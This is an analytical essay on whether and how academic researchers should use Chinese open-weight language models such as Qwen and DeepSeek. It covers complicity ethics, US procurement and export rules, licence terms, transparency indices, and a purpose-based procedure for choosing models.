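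Researchers have to cite the models they use so that readers know which one produced the results, but can choose what else to say about them. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, an essay on the ethics of generative AI, the computer scientist Bowman (2026) argues that merely using a model gives the AI industry no power, but that promoting it uncritically does. The essay isn't about China, but the distinction applies here. A paper that praises Qwen without mentioning its censorship does more for Alibaba's reputation than one that reports its scores and its refusals.

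Bowman also doubts that paying for a subscription does any harm, because investors and lenders support the industry and many subscriptions lose money. This argument is less convincing for a company like Z.ai, which gives models away to sell services. Researchers can usually run the weights themselves or pay another host to run them, so convenience alone is not a good enough reason to pay the developer.

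Publishing a derivative of a model is more serious than using the model. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) notes that tools built on open models are further removed from any wrong done in making the originals, and that some theories of complicity hold that this distance reduces the moral taint. That is plausible for low pay or bad working conditions during the original training, which a derivative does not repeat. Censorship, however, can remain in the weights, as it did in the Japanese model that called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". A researcher who knowingly releases such a model is giving censored answers to new users, as well as helping the original developer. Those users may not know what the model was built on, so they cannot reasonably be blamed.

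### Tainted data, boycotts and tainted money

People sometimes compare using a Chinese model with using the results of Nazi medical experiments. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes the American Medical Association's strict rule on such data. Doctors may use the data only if rigorous analysis has confirmed them, no other data exist and people would certainly die without them. Doctors who use them must disclose their source, acknowledge that the experiments were unethical, give compelling reasons for using them and pay respect to the victims.

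Most uses of Qwen would fail this test, since chemists can use other models, such as Olmo, without putting lives at risk. But the test is strict because the wrongdoing produced the data. Nazi doctors learned how fast people cool in icy water by freezing prisoners. Qwen's ability in chemistry didn't come from the censorship of Tiananmen, and the model would presumably extract melting points just as well without it.

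In another respect, the comparison understates the problem with models, because Alibaba is still training them and can benefit from a citation, while the Nazi doctors no longer can. BBC Science Focus' *Forbidden medicine* quotes the ethicist Sarah Chan, who asks whether using tainted data makes people complicit in the original wrong and whether it encourages more of the same. Her second question is more relevant to Alibaba, although Chinese law would require the censorship whether or not researchers used its models.

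A closer case is the transplant research that used organs from executed prisoners in China. In July 2026, the journal Transplant International retracted a 2015 paper on liver transplants at a hospital in Guangzhou. According to *Retraction* (2026), the authors did not respond to requests to show that the donors were not executed prisoners. The editors did not prove that they were, but considered the lack of verification sufficient. They had good grounds for suspicion, because the researchers behind another paper from the same hospital had already told PLOS ONE that most of its transplant organs in an overlapping period came from executed prisoners (*Retraction*, 2019). The same standard is hard to justify for secret training data, because nobody has comparable evidence about Qwen's data, and a rule against secrecy alone would also exclude GPT, Claude and Llama.

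The second comparison is with academic boycotts. In 2005, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) rejected them in favour of free exchange, whatever governments did, a position set out in *On Academic Boycotts*. It changed its view in 2024. *Academic Boycotts Reconsidered* says that boycotts "can be considered legitimate tactical responses" to conditions incompatible with the mission of higher education, and that individuals should be free to decide. The Academic Engagement Network (AEN) criticised the change during a dispute over Israeli universities. It compared boycotts to a blacklist and objected that they punish academics for their nationality and their government's actions (AEN 2024).

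That objection is weak against a laboratory that only stops using Qwen, since no Chinese scholar loses a publication or a job. It would be much stronger if the laboratory also refused to cite, review or work with researchers at Chinese universities. Quietly choosing Llama is also not a boycott in the usual sense, because a boycott is meant to get someone to change and the laboratory has made no demand.

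The last comparison is with tainted funding, as in Miriam's case. People usually worry that a sponsor will influence the findings or use the grant to gain respectability. A downloaded model gives its developer much less influence than a grant. For instance, Alibaba could not take Qwen back from the researchers who showed that it had memorised test questions. The worry about respectability remains, because good research makes the model look good. The comparison fits best when a developer, American ones included, offers computing credits, early access or a joint project that it can later withdraw.

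### Would refusing make any difference?

The most common defence is that one researcher's refusal changes nothing. De Fine Licht makes a similar point about universities and generative AI in general, arguing that companies build models for everyone, so they would build them regardless of what one university decided.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to distrust this defence. He imagined many torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain, until the victim is in agony. None of them can excuse themselves by saying that their share was too small to notice. De Fine Licht considers this argument but thinks one university's effect is still too small to matter. Foreign researchers' downloads of Chinese models also differ from the torturers' contributions because they do not together cause the harm. China's censorship would continue without them, although they do collectively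 build Qwen's reputation.

Researchers might achieve more by acting together. *Transplant ethics under scrutiny* describes how some doctors called for a boycott of Chinese transplant papers after learning that Chinese surgeons had used prisoners' organs. *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, an article sympathetic to the campaign, credits the academic embargo and dialogue with having "substantially contributed" to progress in China, but does not show how much the embargo achieved on its own. A boycott of Qwen might also have less effect, because the surgeons wanted to publish in foreign journals, whereas Alibaba does not need foreign universities to use Qwen.

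A joint demand would have to be one the developer could meet. Alibaba cannot lawfully offer the Chinese public an uncensored model, but it could probably tell researchers more about its training data or release more of its pretrained versions. De Fine Licht thinks universities have some influence over AI companies because those companies want to hire their graduates and be well regarded by students. Western universities probably have less of this influence over a company in Hangzhou than over one in San Francisco.

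### Must researchers treat American companies the same way?

A second reply is that anyone who avoids Chinese models on moral grounds should also examine American companies' military and surveillance work. De Fine Licht extends this demand for consistency to the computers universities buy, because the mining and manufacture behind them can involve exploitation and environmental damage. If every such connection required a ban, a university could hardly function.

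This shows that researchers can't have a duty to avoid every tainted product. They still have to compare how bad the wrongs are, how much they contribute to each and what else they could use. For example, American forces reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. A researcher who thinks those strikes were wrong and pays for Claude is giving money to its developer, whereas downloading a model from Alibaba pays Alibaba nothing. A researcher who thinks the strikes were justified has no reason to see them as a wrong they could be complicit in.

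Critics of China answer that the two governments are not alike. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that it is a "false equivalence" to compare Chinese censorship with American companies' limits on what their models say, because China's limits come from the state and allow no appeal. Her argument is a good one about content rules, but it does not cover weapons or surveillance. On those issues, democracy may even increase American researchers' responsibility, because they can vote against their government's policies and protest with less fear of prison.

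### Are the developer's staff to blame?

A third reply is that the people who build Qwen or DeepSeek are not the Chinese government. Many may dislike the censorship rules but have to follow them. Lepora and Goodin's formula partly supports this reply, because people who act under pressure bear less blame.

An engineer's lack of freedom does not reduce the responsibility of a foreign researcher who freely publishes a censored model. Lepora and Goodin argue that a contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how guilty the person who commits it is. In one of their examples, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely. The engineer's lack of freedom is still a strong reason not to treat the engineer as a representative of the Communist Party.

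### Duties that the different positions can share

People who disagree about complicity can still agree that researchers should disclose which models they use. A paper should name the exact model and version, who developed it and who ran it. For a derivative model, it should also name the base model and any model whose outputs were used in training. Some users will then avoid the model, and others will know which faults to test for. Without disclosure, researchers may leave out the origin of tainted data, as scientists did from the 1950s to the 1980s when they cited the Nazi cooling experiments, according to The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*

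Anyone who publishes a derivative model also has a duty not to pass on censorship that they know about or could easily have found. How much testing this requires depends on the model's purpose. A laboratory releasing a tool for reading chemistry papers need not ask it about Tibet, but one releasing a general chatbot in Japanese should first ask it about Taiwan in Japanese. If retraining removes the refusals, the laboratory should also check that the new answers are true, because accuracy was a problem with Perplexity's version of R1. If some censorship remains, the laboratory should disclose it in the model's description.

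When a rule about companies is applied too broadly, it is easy to overlook the duty to treat Chinese colleagues fairly. In March 2026, the NeurIPS conference announced that it would not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the policy linked to a US Treasury page covering more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Senior researchers resigned, and the China Computer Federation urged its community to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). China's largest federation of science and technology professionals announced its own boycott (The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, corrected the policy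 and apologised.

A laboratory that avoids Qwen can prevent a similar mistake by stating that its rule applies only to models, not to whom it hires, reviews or writes papers with. It should not expect Chinese members to defend or denounce their government. Some of them may have family in China, or plan to return, and could face trouble if their names appear on a paper about censorship. The head of the laboratory should ask them privately whether they want to take part, and make sure saying no does not harm their careers.

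## What governments, universities and licences already require

A researcher in the United States can lawfully download Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM and run it on university computers for most work. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes American policy in October 2026 as a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for domestic competitors. The White House's framework for reviewing new models does not cover open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Whether a limit applies depends on who pays for the work, who owns the computer and exactly what the rule forbids.

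### An app, a service or the weights

Within weeks of DeepSeek's app becoming popular in January 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned it from state-owned devices. Taiwan told government agencies, public schools and state-owned companies not to use DeepSeek, and Australia ordered government bodies to remove its products, apps and web services from their systems. In South Korea, several ministries blocked the service on work computers, and DeepSeek withdrew its app from app stores for about ten weeks at the privacy regulator's request.

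Officials were mainly worried about data going to China, which doesn't happen when a researcher runs the weights locally. But a rule may still cover local use, depending on its wording. An order against "DeepSeek products" may include the weights, even on a machine with no internet connection, though an order against "the DeepSeek app" does not. For researchers at American public universities, it also matters whether the university counts as a state agency and which developers are on the state's current list.

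The University of Texas at Austin blocked TikTok on its campus networks in January 2023, after the governor banned the app from state devices. Academics who studied social media sued because the ban hindered their research and teaching, but a federal judge upheld it that December. A similar block on DeepSeek's service would stop researchers from studying the chatbot that the public uses, but not from using model weights they had already downloaded from Hugging Face.

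Two large American research funders restrict AI in peer review. In June 2023, the National Institutes of Health told reviewers not to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, which also rules out models run locally. That December, the National Science Foundation set a narrower rule, prohibiting reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved. Both rules apply regardless of the developer's country, and they don't limit which models grant holders use for research.

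These rules take four basic forms, which leave a researcher with different options:

| What the rule does | Developer's own app or website | Same model on another company's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans the app on certain devices | Forbidden on those devices | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blocks the developer's service on a network | Forbidden on that network | Allowed | Allowed |
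| Forbids sending confidential data to outside services | Forbidden for that data | Forbidden for that data | Allowed |
| Bans all AI from the developer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A student who examines Qwen's internal workings and a chemist who uses it to extract melting points both use the model's weights, so only a rule that covers the weights would stop them.

### Work for the Pentagon

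In December 2025, the US Congress enacted the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text from AGORA), which requires the Department of Defense to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer. Contractors may not use such AI in performing a contract with the department. The ban also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent, and it applies even when the weights are run offline.

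Contractors have to stop using another Chinese company's models only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance against them. The law tells the Secretary to consider excluding AI from companies that are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that appear on certain US government lists. A developer would not fall under this rule just for being based in Abu Dhabi, because Congress wrote it for adversaries of the United States, not for authoritarian states in general.

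The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors will have to investigate a model's origins and ownership. That could be difficult for derivatives. The section covers the Llama models distilled from R1, because DeepSeek did the distilling. It does not say whether a derivative made by another company, such as Perplexity's retrained R1 1776, still counts as DeepSeek's, and a contractor would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

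The ban applies only to work on the contract, so a university laboratory with a Pentagon contract can still use DeepSeek in an unrelated project. The section does not mention grants, which fund much academic defence research, though a grant may have its own conditions.

The Secretary can waive the ban for "scientifically valid research", but only case by case and only when necessary. A team studying DeepSeek's censorship would presumably have a much better claim to a waiver than one that could do the same work with Olmo. The rules may soon change again, because by mid-October 2026 the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

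### Proposals for the rest of the government

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would apply to every federal agency. A council that oversees the security of government purchasing would list AI developed by foreign adversaries and update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies would then have to "review and consider" removing the listed products, which is weaker than a ban, and could make exceptions for scientifically valid research. The bill defines a "foreign adversary" as a country, so it is unclear whether the list would include a model built by a private Chinese company.

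The No Adversarial AI Act has sponsors from both parties, but PolicySoup's tracking page still listed it in committee in September 2026, so it imposes no duties yet.

The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want stricter rules. Their November 2026 report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal ban would have a narrow waiver process. If Congress adopted the ban, a laboratory could, for example, lose the use of Qwen on a NASA contract as well as a Pentagon one.

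The chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. With these records, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start, and the records would be useful even to people who oppose a ban. The report, which the House Committee on Homeland Security posted, also proposes building American open-weight models, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation, among other measures, but none of its recommendations is law.

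### What Zhipu's listing forbids

Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, but the listing doesn't forbid researchers to download its GLM models, fine-tune the weights or publish the results. The list restricts exports to the organisations on it, according to Just Security. An American generally needs a licence to send Zhipu any goods, software or technical information that export controls cover. Downloading GLM sends nothing to Zhipu, and openly published research is generally outside the export rules.

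A researcher could break export-control rules by sending something to Zhipu privately. Emailing unpublished code to the company's engineers to help them fix a fault might require a licence. Typing controlled technical data into Zhipu's online service might also require one, even though the same prompt would be harmless if the model ran on the university's own machine. Anyone planning to work with the company directly should first ask the university's export-control office.

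The listing also puts Zhipu among the companies whose AI the Secretary of Defense may exclude. Zhou reports that as of October 2026, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction companies that engage in it. Full Treasury sanctions would be much stricter than the Entity List because they prohibit Americans from almost all dealings with the target, including payments and joint projects.

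### One standard for American and foreign models

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* is a proposal from the think tank CNAS that Just Security published in August 2026. Its first step is for CAISI and similar bodies in allied countries to assess Chinese models together and publish the results within days, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Earlier, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat in the Commerce Department for months.

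The government and American developers would next agree on a standard that limits how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards, how easily attackers can hijack it and how far it follows a foreign adversary's ideology. The standard would also cover back doors. Any model that met it would count as safe, whether American or foreign, open or closed.

One standard for everyone would be fairer than a ban by nationality, but two of these measurements are harder to apply than the proposal suggests. A test can find a back door but cannot prove that a model has none. A test for a foreign adversary's ideology would count against Claude if it favoured the Chinese government in its Chinese answers, but not against an American model that favoured the American government. Researchers in Brazil or Kenya would need a test for bias towards any government.

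Nationality matters again at the proposal's last stage, restriction. The Commerce Department has a programme for controlling foreign information technology, which it used against Kaspersky and, in January 2025, against connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The proposal suggests using this programme to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to their developers' services. An American model that failed the same tests would not face this restriction.

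According to the proposal, no ban can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A university could therefore keep running a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own machines, but a group that rents Qwen from an American host would lose access.

The standard would be voluntary at first, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology cannot make its guidelines binding. But its guidance on protecting sensitive government information was also voluntary at first and is now a condition of defence contracts, so universities might first encounter a standard for language models in a contract.

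### Licences and Chinese courts

A licence can restrict researchers even where the government doesn't. Seth Hays of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, writes in its online journal that users of Chinese open-weight models agree to contracts shaped by Chinese regulation. One of Tencent's licences, for example, forbids using the model in ways that violate the "social ethics and moral standards" of other places. Hays thinks this could cover a model's account of the Cultural Revolution or of Taiwan's international status, and says disputes over such terms would go to Chinese courts.

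The clause would worry a historian of modern China more than a chemist. But Hays gives no example of a developer enforcing it, and recommends that governments watch for abuse. One proposed remedy is to send disputes to a neutral place, such as Singapore or London.

The warning applies to some Chinese models more than others. Qwen3 and R1 use standard American licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT respectively, which do not restrict what a model may be used to say or specify which country's courts hear disputes. Under Apache 2.0, the copyright permission is also irrevocable, so Alibaba can't withdraw it from Qwen3 users who keep to the terms.

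Hays also criticises DeepSeek V3's licence for omitting a common restriction on using AI in policing, immigration and the courts, and takes this as a sign that DeepSeek shares the Chinese government's outlook. The omission is weak evidence of that, because the MIT and Apache licences don't include the restriction either.

Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Few laboratories meet both conditions, but the companies they rent from may. Those companies may not have checked the models they host. Microsoft, for example, says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones.

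### Whether Beijing will stop the releases

The Chinese government could also stop developers from releasing new weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the China specialist Graham Webster argues that it has the power to do so but has not decided whether it should. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster does not read the speech as a promise that releases will continue.

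Chinese officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Webster infers that they did not consider the risks unacceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Beijing would be more likely to crack down over a model that made cyberattacks on Chinese targets much easier.

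Fedasiuk is more confident that the strongest models will stop being freely downloadable. Laboratories can prepare for either outcome by keeping their own copy of the exact weights they use and the licence that came with them. They should also test their methods on another developer's models before they need to switch.

### The NeurIPS dispute

These rules all concern models, but the NeurIPS conference briefly restricted researchers by where they worked. Its March 2026 policy on sanctioned institutions would have barred a Huawei researcher from submitting a paper even if the work had used only Llama, but would have allowed a submission from an American who had used only Qwen.

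The mistake came from treating different US restrictions as the same. The Standard names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. Both are on a Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in their securities, but the list does not prevent a conference from reviewing their employees' papers. In its apology, NeurIPS said its corrected policy matched those of ACM and IEEE, two professional societies that run many computing conferences. NeurIPS still has to comply with the sanctions that apply to it.

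The China Association for Science and Technology had accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Even after the apology, the association continued to refuse to count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work, according to The Wire China (2026). One researcher at a Chinese university was still unsure whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked for institutions with different constraints.

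NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, and its organisers include a researcher from Peking University. Chinese scientists can take part if their institutions are not under the sanctions the conference must follow, but an accepted paper may do less for their careers at home.

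## Transparency and governance criteria applied to real models

The law leaves most academic researchers free to use any model they can download. A laboratory that wants a stricter rule has to write its own, and should be able to defend that rule to a student who would have preferred Qwen and to a colleague in Hangzhou who helped build the model.

### What makes a criterion democratic

A *democratic* criterion for choosing models is based on public reasons, applies the same test to every developer, and lets the people it affects inspect the evidence and raise objections. "Democratic" describes how researchers judge a model, so models from autocracies and democracies alike can pass or fail.

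Reasons are public in this sense if people with different politics can understand and dispute them. If researchers object to a model because the law requires its developer to restrict answers on a subject their study measures, a Chinese engineer could reply that the law exempts her laboratory, or that tests find no effect on that subject. "We don't trust Chinese companies" gives her no specific claim to dispute.

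Applying the same test to every model is hard because a test of slant needs a baseline. If researchers measure Qwen only against GPT, they treat GPT as neutral. Arbabi and Kerschbaum avoid this by not assuming that any of the models they compare is unbiased, though their method would still miss a slant that all the models share.

A model affects its users and the people it describes, as well as its developer. A Uyghur exile whose history a model distorts has more at stake than Alibaba does, but can object only if the evidence is public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly concern information that companies share privately. Chinese providers file security assessments with their government, and American officials get early access to some models. Either process might uncover a fault, but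 outsiders could not check the findings.

### Nine things to check

Five of the criteria concern what the developer has disclosed:

- **Weights.** Can anyone download the exact version, and the pretrained version it came from?
- **Data.** Can outsiders read the training text, or at least learn where it came from and what the developer removed?
- **Code.** Has the developer released the programs that prepared the data and trained the model?
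- **Content rules.** What did the developer train the model to refuse, avoid or assert, and do the rules differ between countries?
- **Earlier models.** Which models supplied weights or training examples?

The other four concern who has power over the developer:

- **Ownership and funding.** Who pays for the work, and who can replace the people in charge?
- **Legal duties to censor.** Does the law make the developer suppress true statements or peaceful criticism?
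- **Outside audit.** Can people whom the developer did not choose examine the model and publish what they find?
- **Remedies in court.** Could the developer challenge a government order, or an injured person sue, before judges whom the government does not control?

### What existing standards measure

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies only if people may use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and code, and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still explain how it filtered that data. A developer that removed accounts of a massacre from its training data would therefore have to disclose the filter. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's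 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the information about data that the definition requires.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the team had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and the American companies xAI and Midjourney 14 each (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. The index leaves out universities and non-profits, so Olmo and Apertus have no score. GLM has no score either, because its developer, Zhipu, did not respond to the team's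 invitation.

A small group at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the European Open Source AI Index. Its founders wanted to expose *open-washing*, in which a company calls a model open because one part of it is. The index began with 14 criteria, and its 2026 entries use 12, covering data, weights, code, documentation and licences. It rates the pretrained model and the finished model separately, which helps anyone who suspects that later training introduced a slant. It has no criterion for ownership, law or political control.

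The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-weight model from China, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name large public datasets, the websites that supplied the most text, and any publicly marketed models whose outputs they trained on. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they can describe many private datasets in general terms. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

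For most developers, the list of websites covers the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. This list would be a poor guide to state propaganda, since Waight and colleagues found most copies of Chinese state media text outside known government and news sites.

Compliance also started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The EU could not enforce the rule until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

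Together, the four standards cover disclosure fairly well and governance badly:

| Criterion | Open Source AI Definition | Transparency index | European index | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Data | Detailed description | Sources, size and access | Covered | Main sources |
| Code | Required | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Content rules | Filtering of data | Rules for the model's behaviour, regional differences | Not covered | Removal of illegal content |
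| Earlier models | Part of the data description | Covered | Names the base model | Models that generated training data |
| Ownership and funding | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Developer's identity only |
| Duty to censor | Not covered | Only through regional differences | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outside audit | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Officials can check the summary |
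| Remedies in court | Not covered | Developer's policy on suing outside testers | Not covered | Not covered, though the summary may help people to sue |

A researcher who wants to know about governance therefore has to read laws, company documents and the press.

### BLOOM and open governance

BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, came from an early project that tried to share decisions as well as files. About 1,000 people took part in the project, a year-long workshop called BigScience. *Social Context of LLMs* (2022), by Jernite, Talat and other participants, describes how they planned the release so that language communities could examine the model whatever their location or affiliation.

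Anyone in the workshop could propose a test, and participants combined the proposals into a common set. They regarded their bias tests as one-sided, because such tests can reveal a serious problem but cannot prove that none exists. They also published a description of the model and planned to update it with new results.

The participants in BLOOM gave reasons for the restrictions in its licence. They first considered banning commercial use, but found it hard to define and often a poor guide to harm, so they forbade particular harmful uses instead. The Open Source Initiative does not allow restrictions on what people use a system for, so a model like BLOOM can fail a test of openness because its makers tried to govern it responsibly.

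BigScience met the first condition for a democratic criterion well, and the third only in part. Participants could object during the workshop, but they were self-selected, and no electorate could remove them. The collaboration was also winding down as BLOOM's training ended. A laboratory using the model now can read the project's reasons but would have trouble finding a body with authority to hear a complaint.

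### Five models compared

**Qwen3.** Alibaba did not submit a report to the transparency index, so the index's researchers compiled one from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* records that the company gives the amount of training text (36 trillion tokens) but not its main sources. Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens for "safety", among other things, without explaining what counted as unsafe. It did not publish rules for what the model may say or explain how they differ between countries. The report also notes an apparent data-licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster.

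Alibaba earned points for naming the earlier Qwen models that generated some of the training data. US agencies accuse it of distilling American models, and if they are right, that list may be incomplete. The index measures what a company discloses, and its researchers cannot check everything the company left out.

Each of these entries applies to only one version of a model. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* finds no pretrained version of Qwen3-Coder. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but put limits on the larger Max model.

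**GPT.** OpenAI keeps the weights and training data of its leading GPT models secret, although it has released the weights of gpt-oss and the much older GPT-2. The model it entered in the transparency index earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size or the models it derives from. OpenAI does publish the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI under an agreement with California's attorney general. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine are supposed to put the charitable mission first while running a business that seeks returns for investors.

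**Olmo 3.** When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched its openness index, the Olmo family had the highest score, 89 points. The Allen Institute for AI released the weights, data and code, as well as the examples it used to train the model after pretraining, so outsiders can read the examples that taught the model to refuse requests.

A Swiss public consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. It came second in the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026, two places above Olmo. Apertus shows why state funding alone should not count against a model. Swiss voters can replace the politicians who approve the budget, and Swiss courts can rule against them.

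**K2-V2.** The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi founded, releases K2-V2 through its LLM360 project. The model came 13th in the same index, ahead of every model from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba. The United Arab Emirates punishes online criticism of its rulers, but it has no known rules like China's for training models.

| Criterion | Qwen3 | GPT | Olmo 3 | Apertus | K2-V2 |
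|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content rules | No | Published | Readable in training data | Readable in training data | Readable in training data |
| Earlier models | Own models named | No | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Ownership and funding | Listed company | Foundation and private investors | Non-profit, with US government and Nvidia grants | Swiss public institutions | Abu Dhabi government |
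| Duty to censor | Yes | None known | None known | None known | General speech laws |
| What outsiders can examine | Weights and answers | Answers | Everything released | Everything released | Everything released |
| Independent courts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main sources | Stanford CRFM | Wan and colleagues; *OpenAI Report Card* | Artificial Analysis | Mozilla | European Open Source AI Index |

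The entry on Qwen's code relies on the European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B*, which found only sparse training code for a closely related Alibaba model.

### Where openness and political freedom come apart

YuLan-Mini, a small Chinese-English model from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University in Beijing, is the most open model in the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026. The index's *YuLan* records that the developers published the weights, datasets and code, along with a peer-reviewed paper and a full list of data sources. Qwen, another Chinese model, is near the bottom of the same list of about 120 models. Abu Dhabi's models are also ranked far apart, with K2-V2 near the top and Falcon in the bottom third.

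A researcher could count how often YuLan-Mini's Chinese training text mentions the Tiananmen killings and compare the result with another large collection of Chinese web pages, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen. A big shortfall in YuLan-Mini's text would suggest that somebody had filtered it, although the comparison would miss anything censors had already removed from the web.

But the people who know YuLan-Mini best work at a Chinese state university, where publishing such a finding could end a career. Disclosure in an unfree country may therefore help foreigners more than it helps the citizens whose history is concerned. American journalists and academics are free to publish what they find about GPT, but they have little to examine.

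Transparency and governance should be assessed separately because a combined score might rate K2-V2 and GPT equally, even though K2-V2 comes from a state that punishes dissent and GPT from a company that withholds its training data.

### A decision procedure that depends on purpose

A laboratory can use the criteria in five steps:

1. **Name the task.** Write down what the model will do and what the paper will claim.
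2. **Find which criteria bear on it.** For each one, explain how a bad answer could change the result or harm someone. Drop those with no such explanation.
3. **Set a minimum.** Do this before testing any model, so that nobody adjusts the rule to suit a favourite.
4. **Check alternatives.** Apply the same minimum to models from unrelated developers, and make sure that each can do the task well enough.
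5. **Disclose.** Publish the exact version, the minimum and the results of the models that failed.

A minimum score in each area works better than a total because strength in one area can hide a gap in another when scores are added up. A company that disclosed nothing about its data, code or computing could still earn 66 points on the transparency index, far above the average, even though its model would be useless to someone who needed the data.

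Some laboratories will also have moral reasons to avoid a developer. They should state these separately, so that readers do not mistake them for doubts about the results.

### A study of model internals

A group that wants to know how a model keeps track of which object is in which box needs the model's weights. To find out when the model learns to do this, the group also needs copies of the model saved during training, and to explain what caused the change, it needs the training data as well. This agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' checklist, in which the information a study needs depends on its claims.

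The group drops the criterion on censorship law because such law has no plausible effect on a story about boxes. It also drops the criteria on ownership and courts. It requires at least downloadable weights, copies of the model saved during training, public data and a licence that permits it to publish altered versions.

GPT is unsuitable for either question, and Qwen3 is good enough only for the first. Olmo 3 and K2-V2 are suitable for both, and the group chooses Olmo 3 because it comes in a smaller size that fits on their machines. They then repeat the first part on Qwen3 to find out whether the mechanism is specific to Olmo.

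K2-V2 remains an acceptable substitute. Members who object to Abu Dhabi's government can raise that as a moral reason, but they should then consider Olmo's US government funding in the same way.

### A study of political texts

Suppose a political scientist wants a model to mark which of 100,000 newspaper articles from mainland China, Taiwan and the United States blame protesters for violence. Content rules and duties to censor matter because either could make the model treat one country's articles differently. The models it was built from matter too, since a derivative of Qwen might have inherited its slant. She also needs weights that don't change, so that others can repeat the work.

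She requires that the model refuse no more than 1 percent of the articles from any country and that its errors change the difference between any two countries by no more than 3 percentage points.

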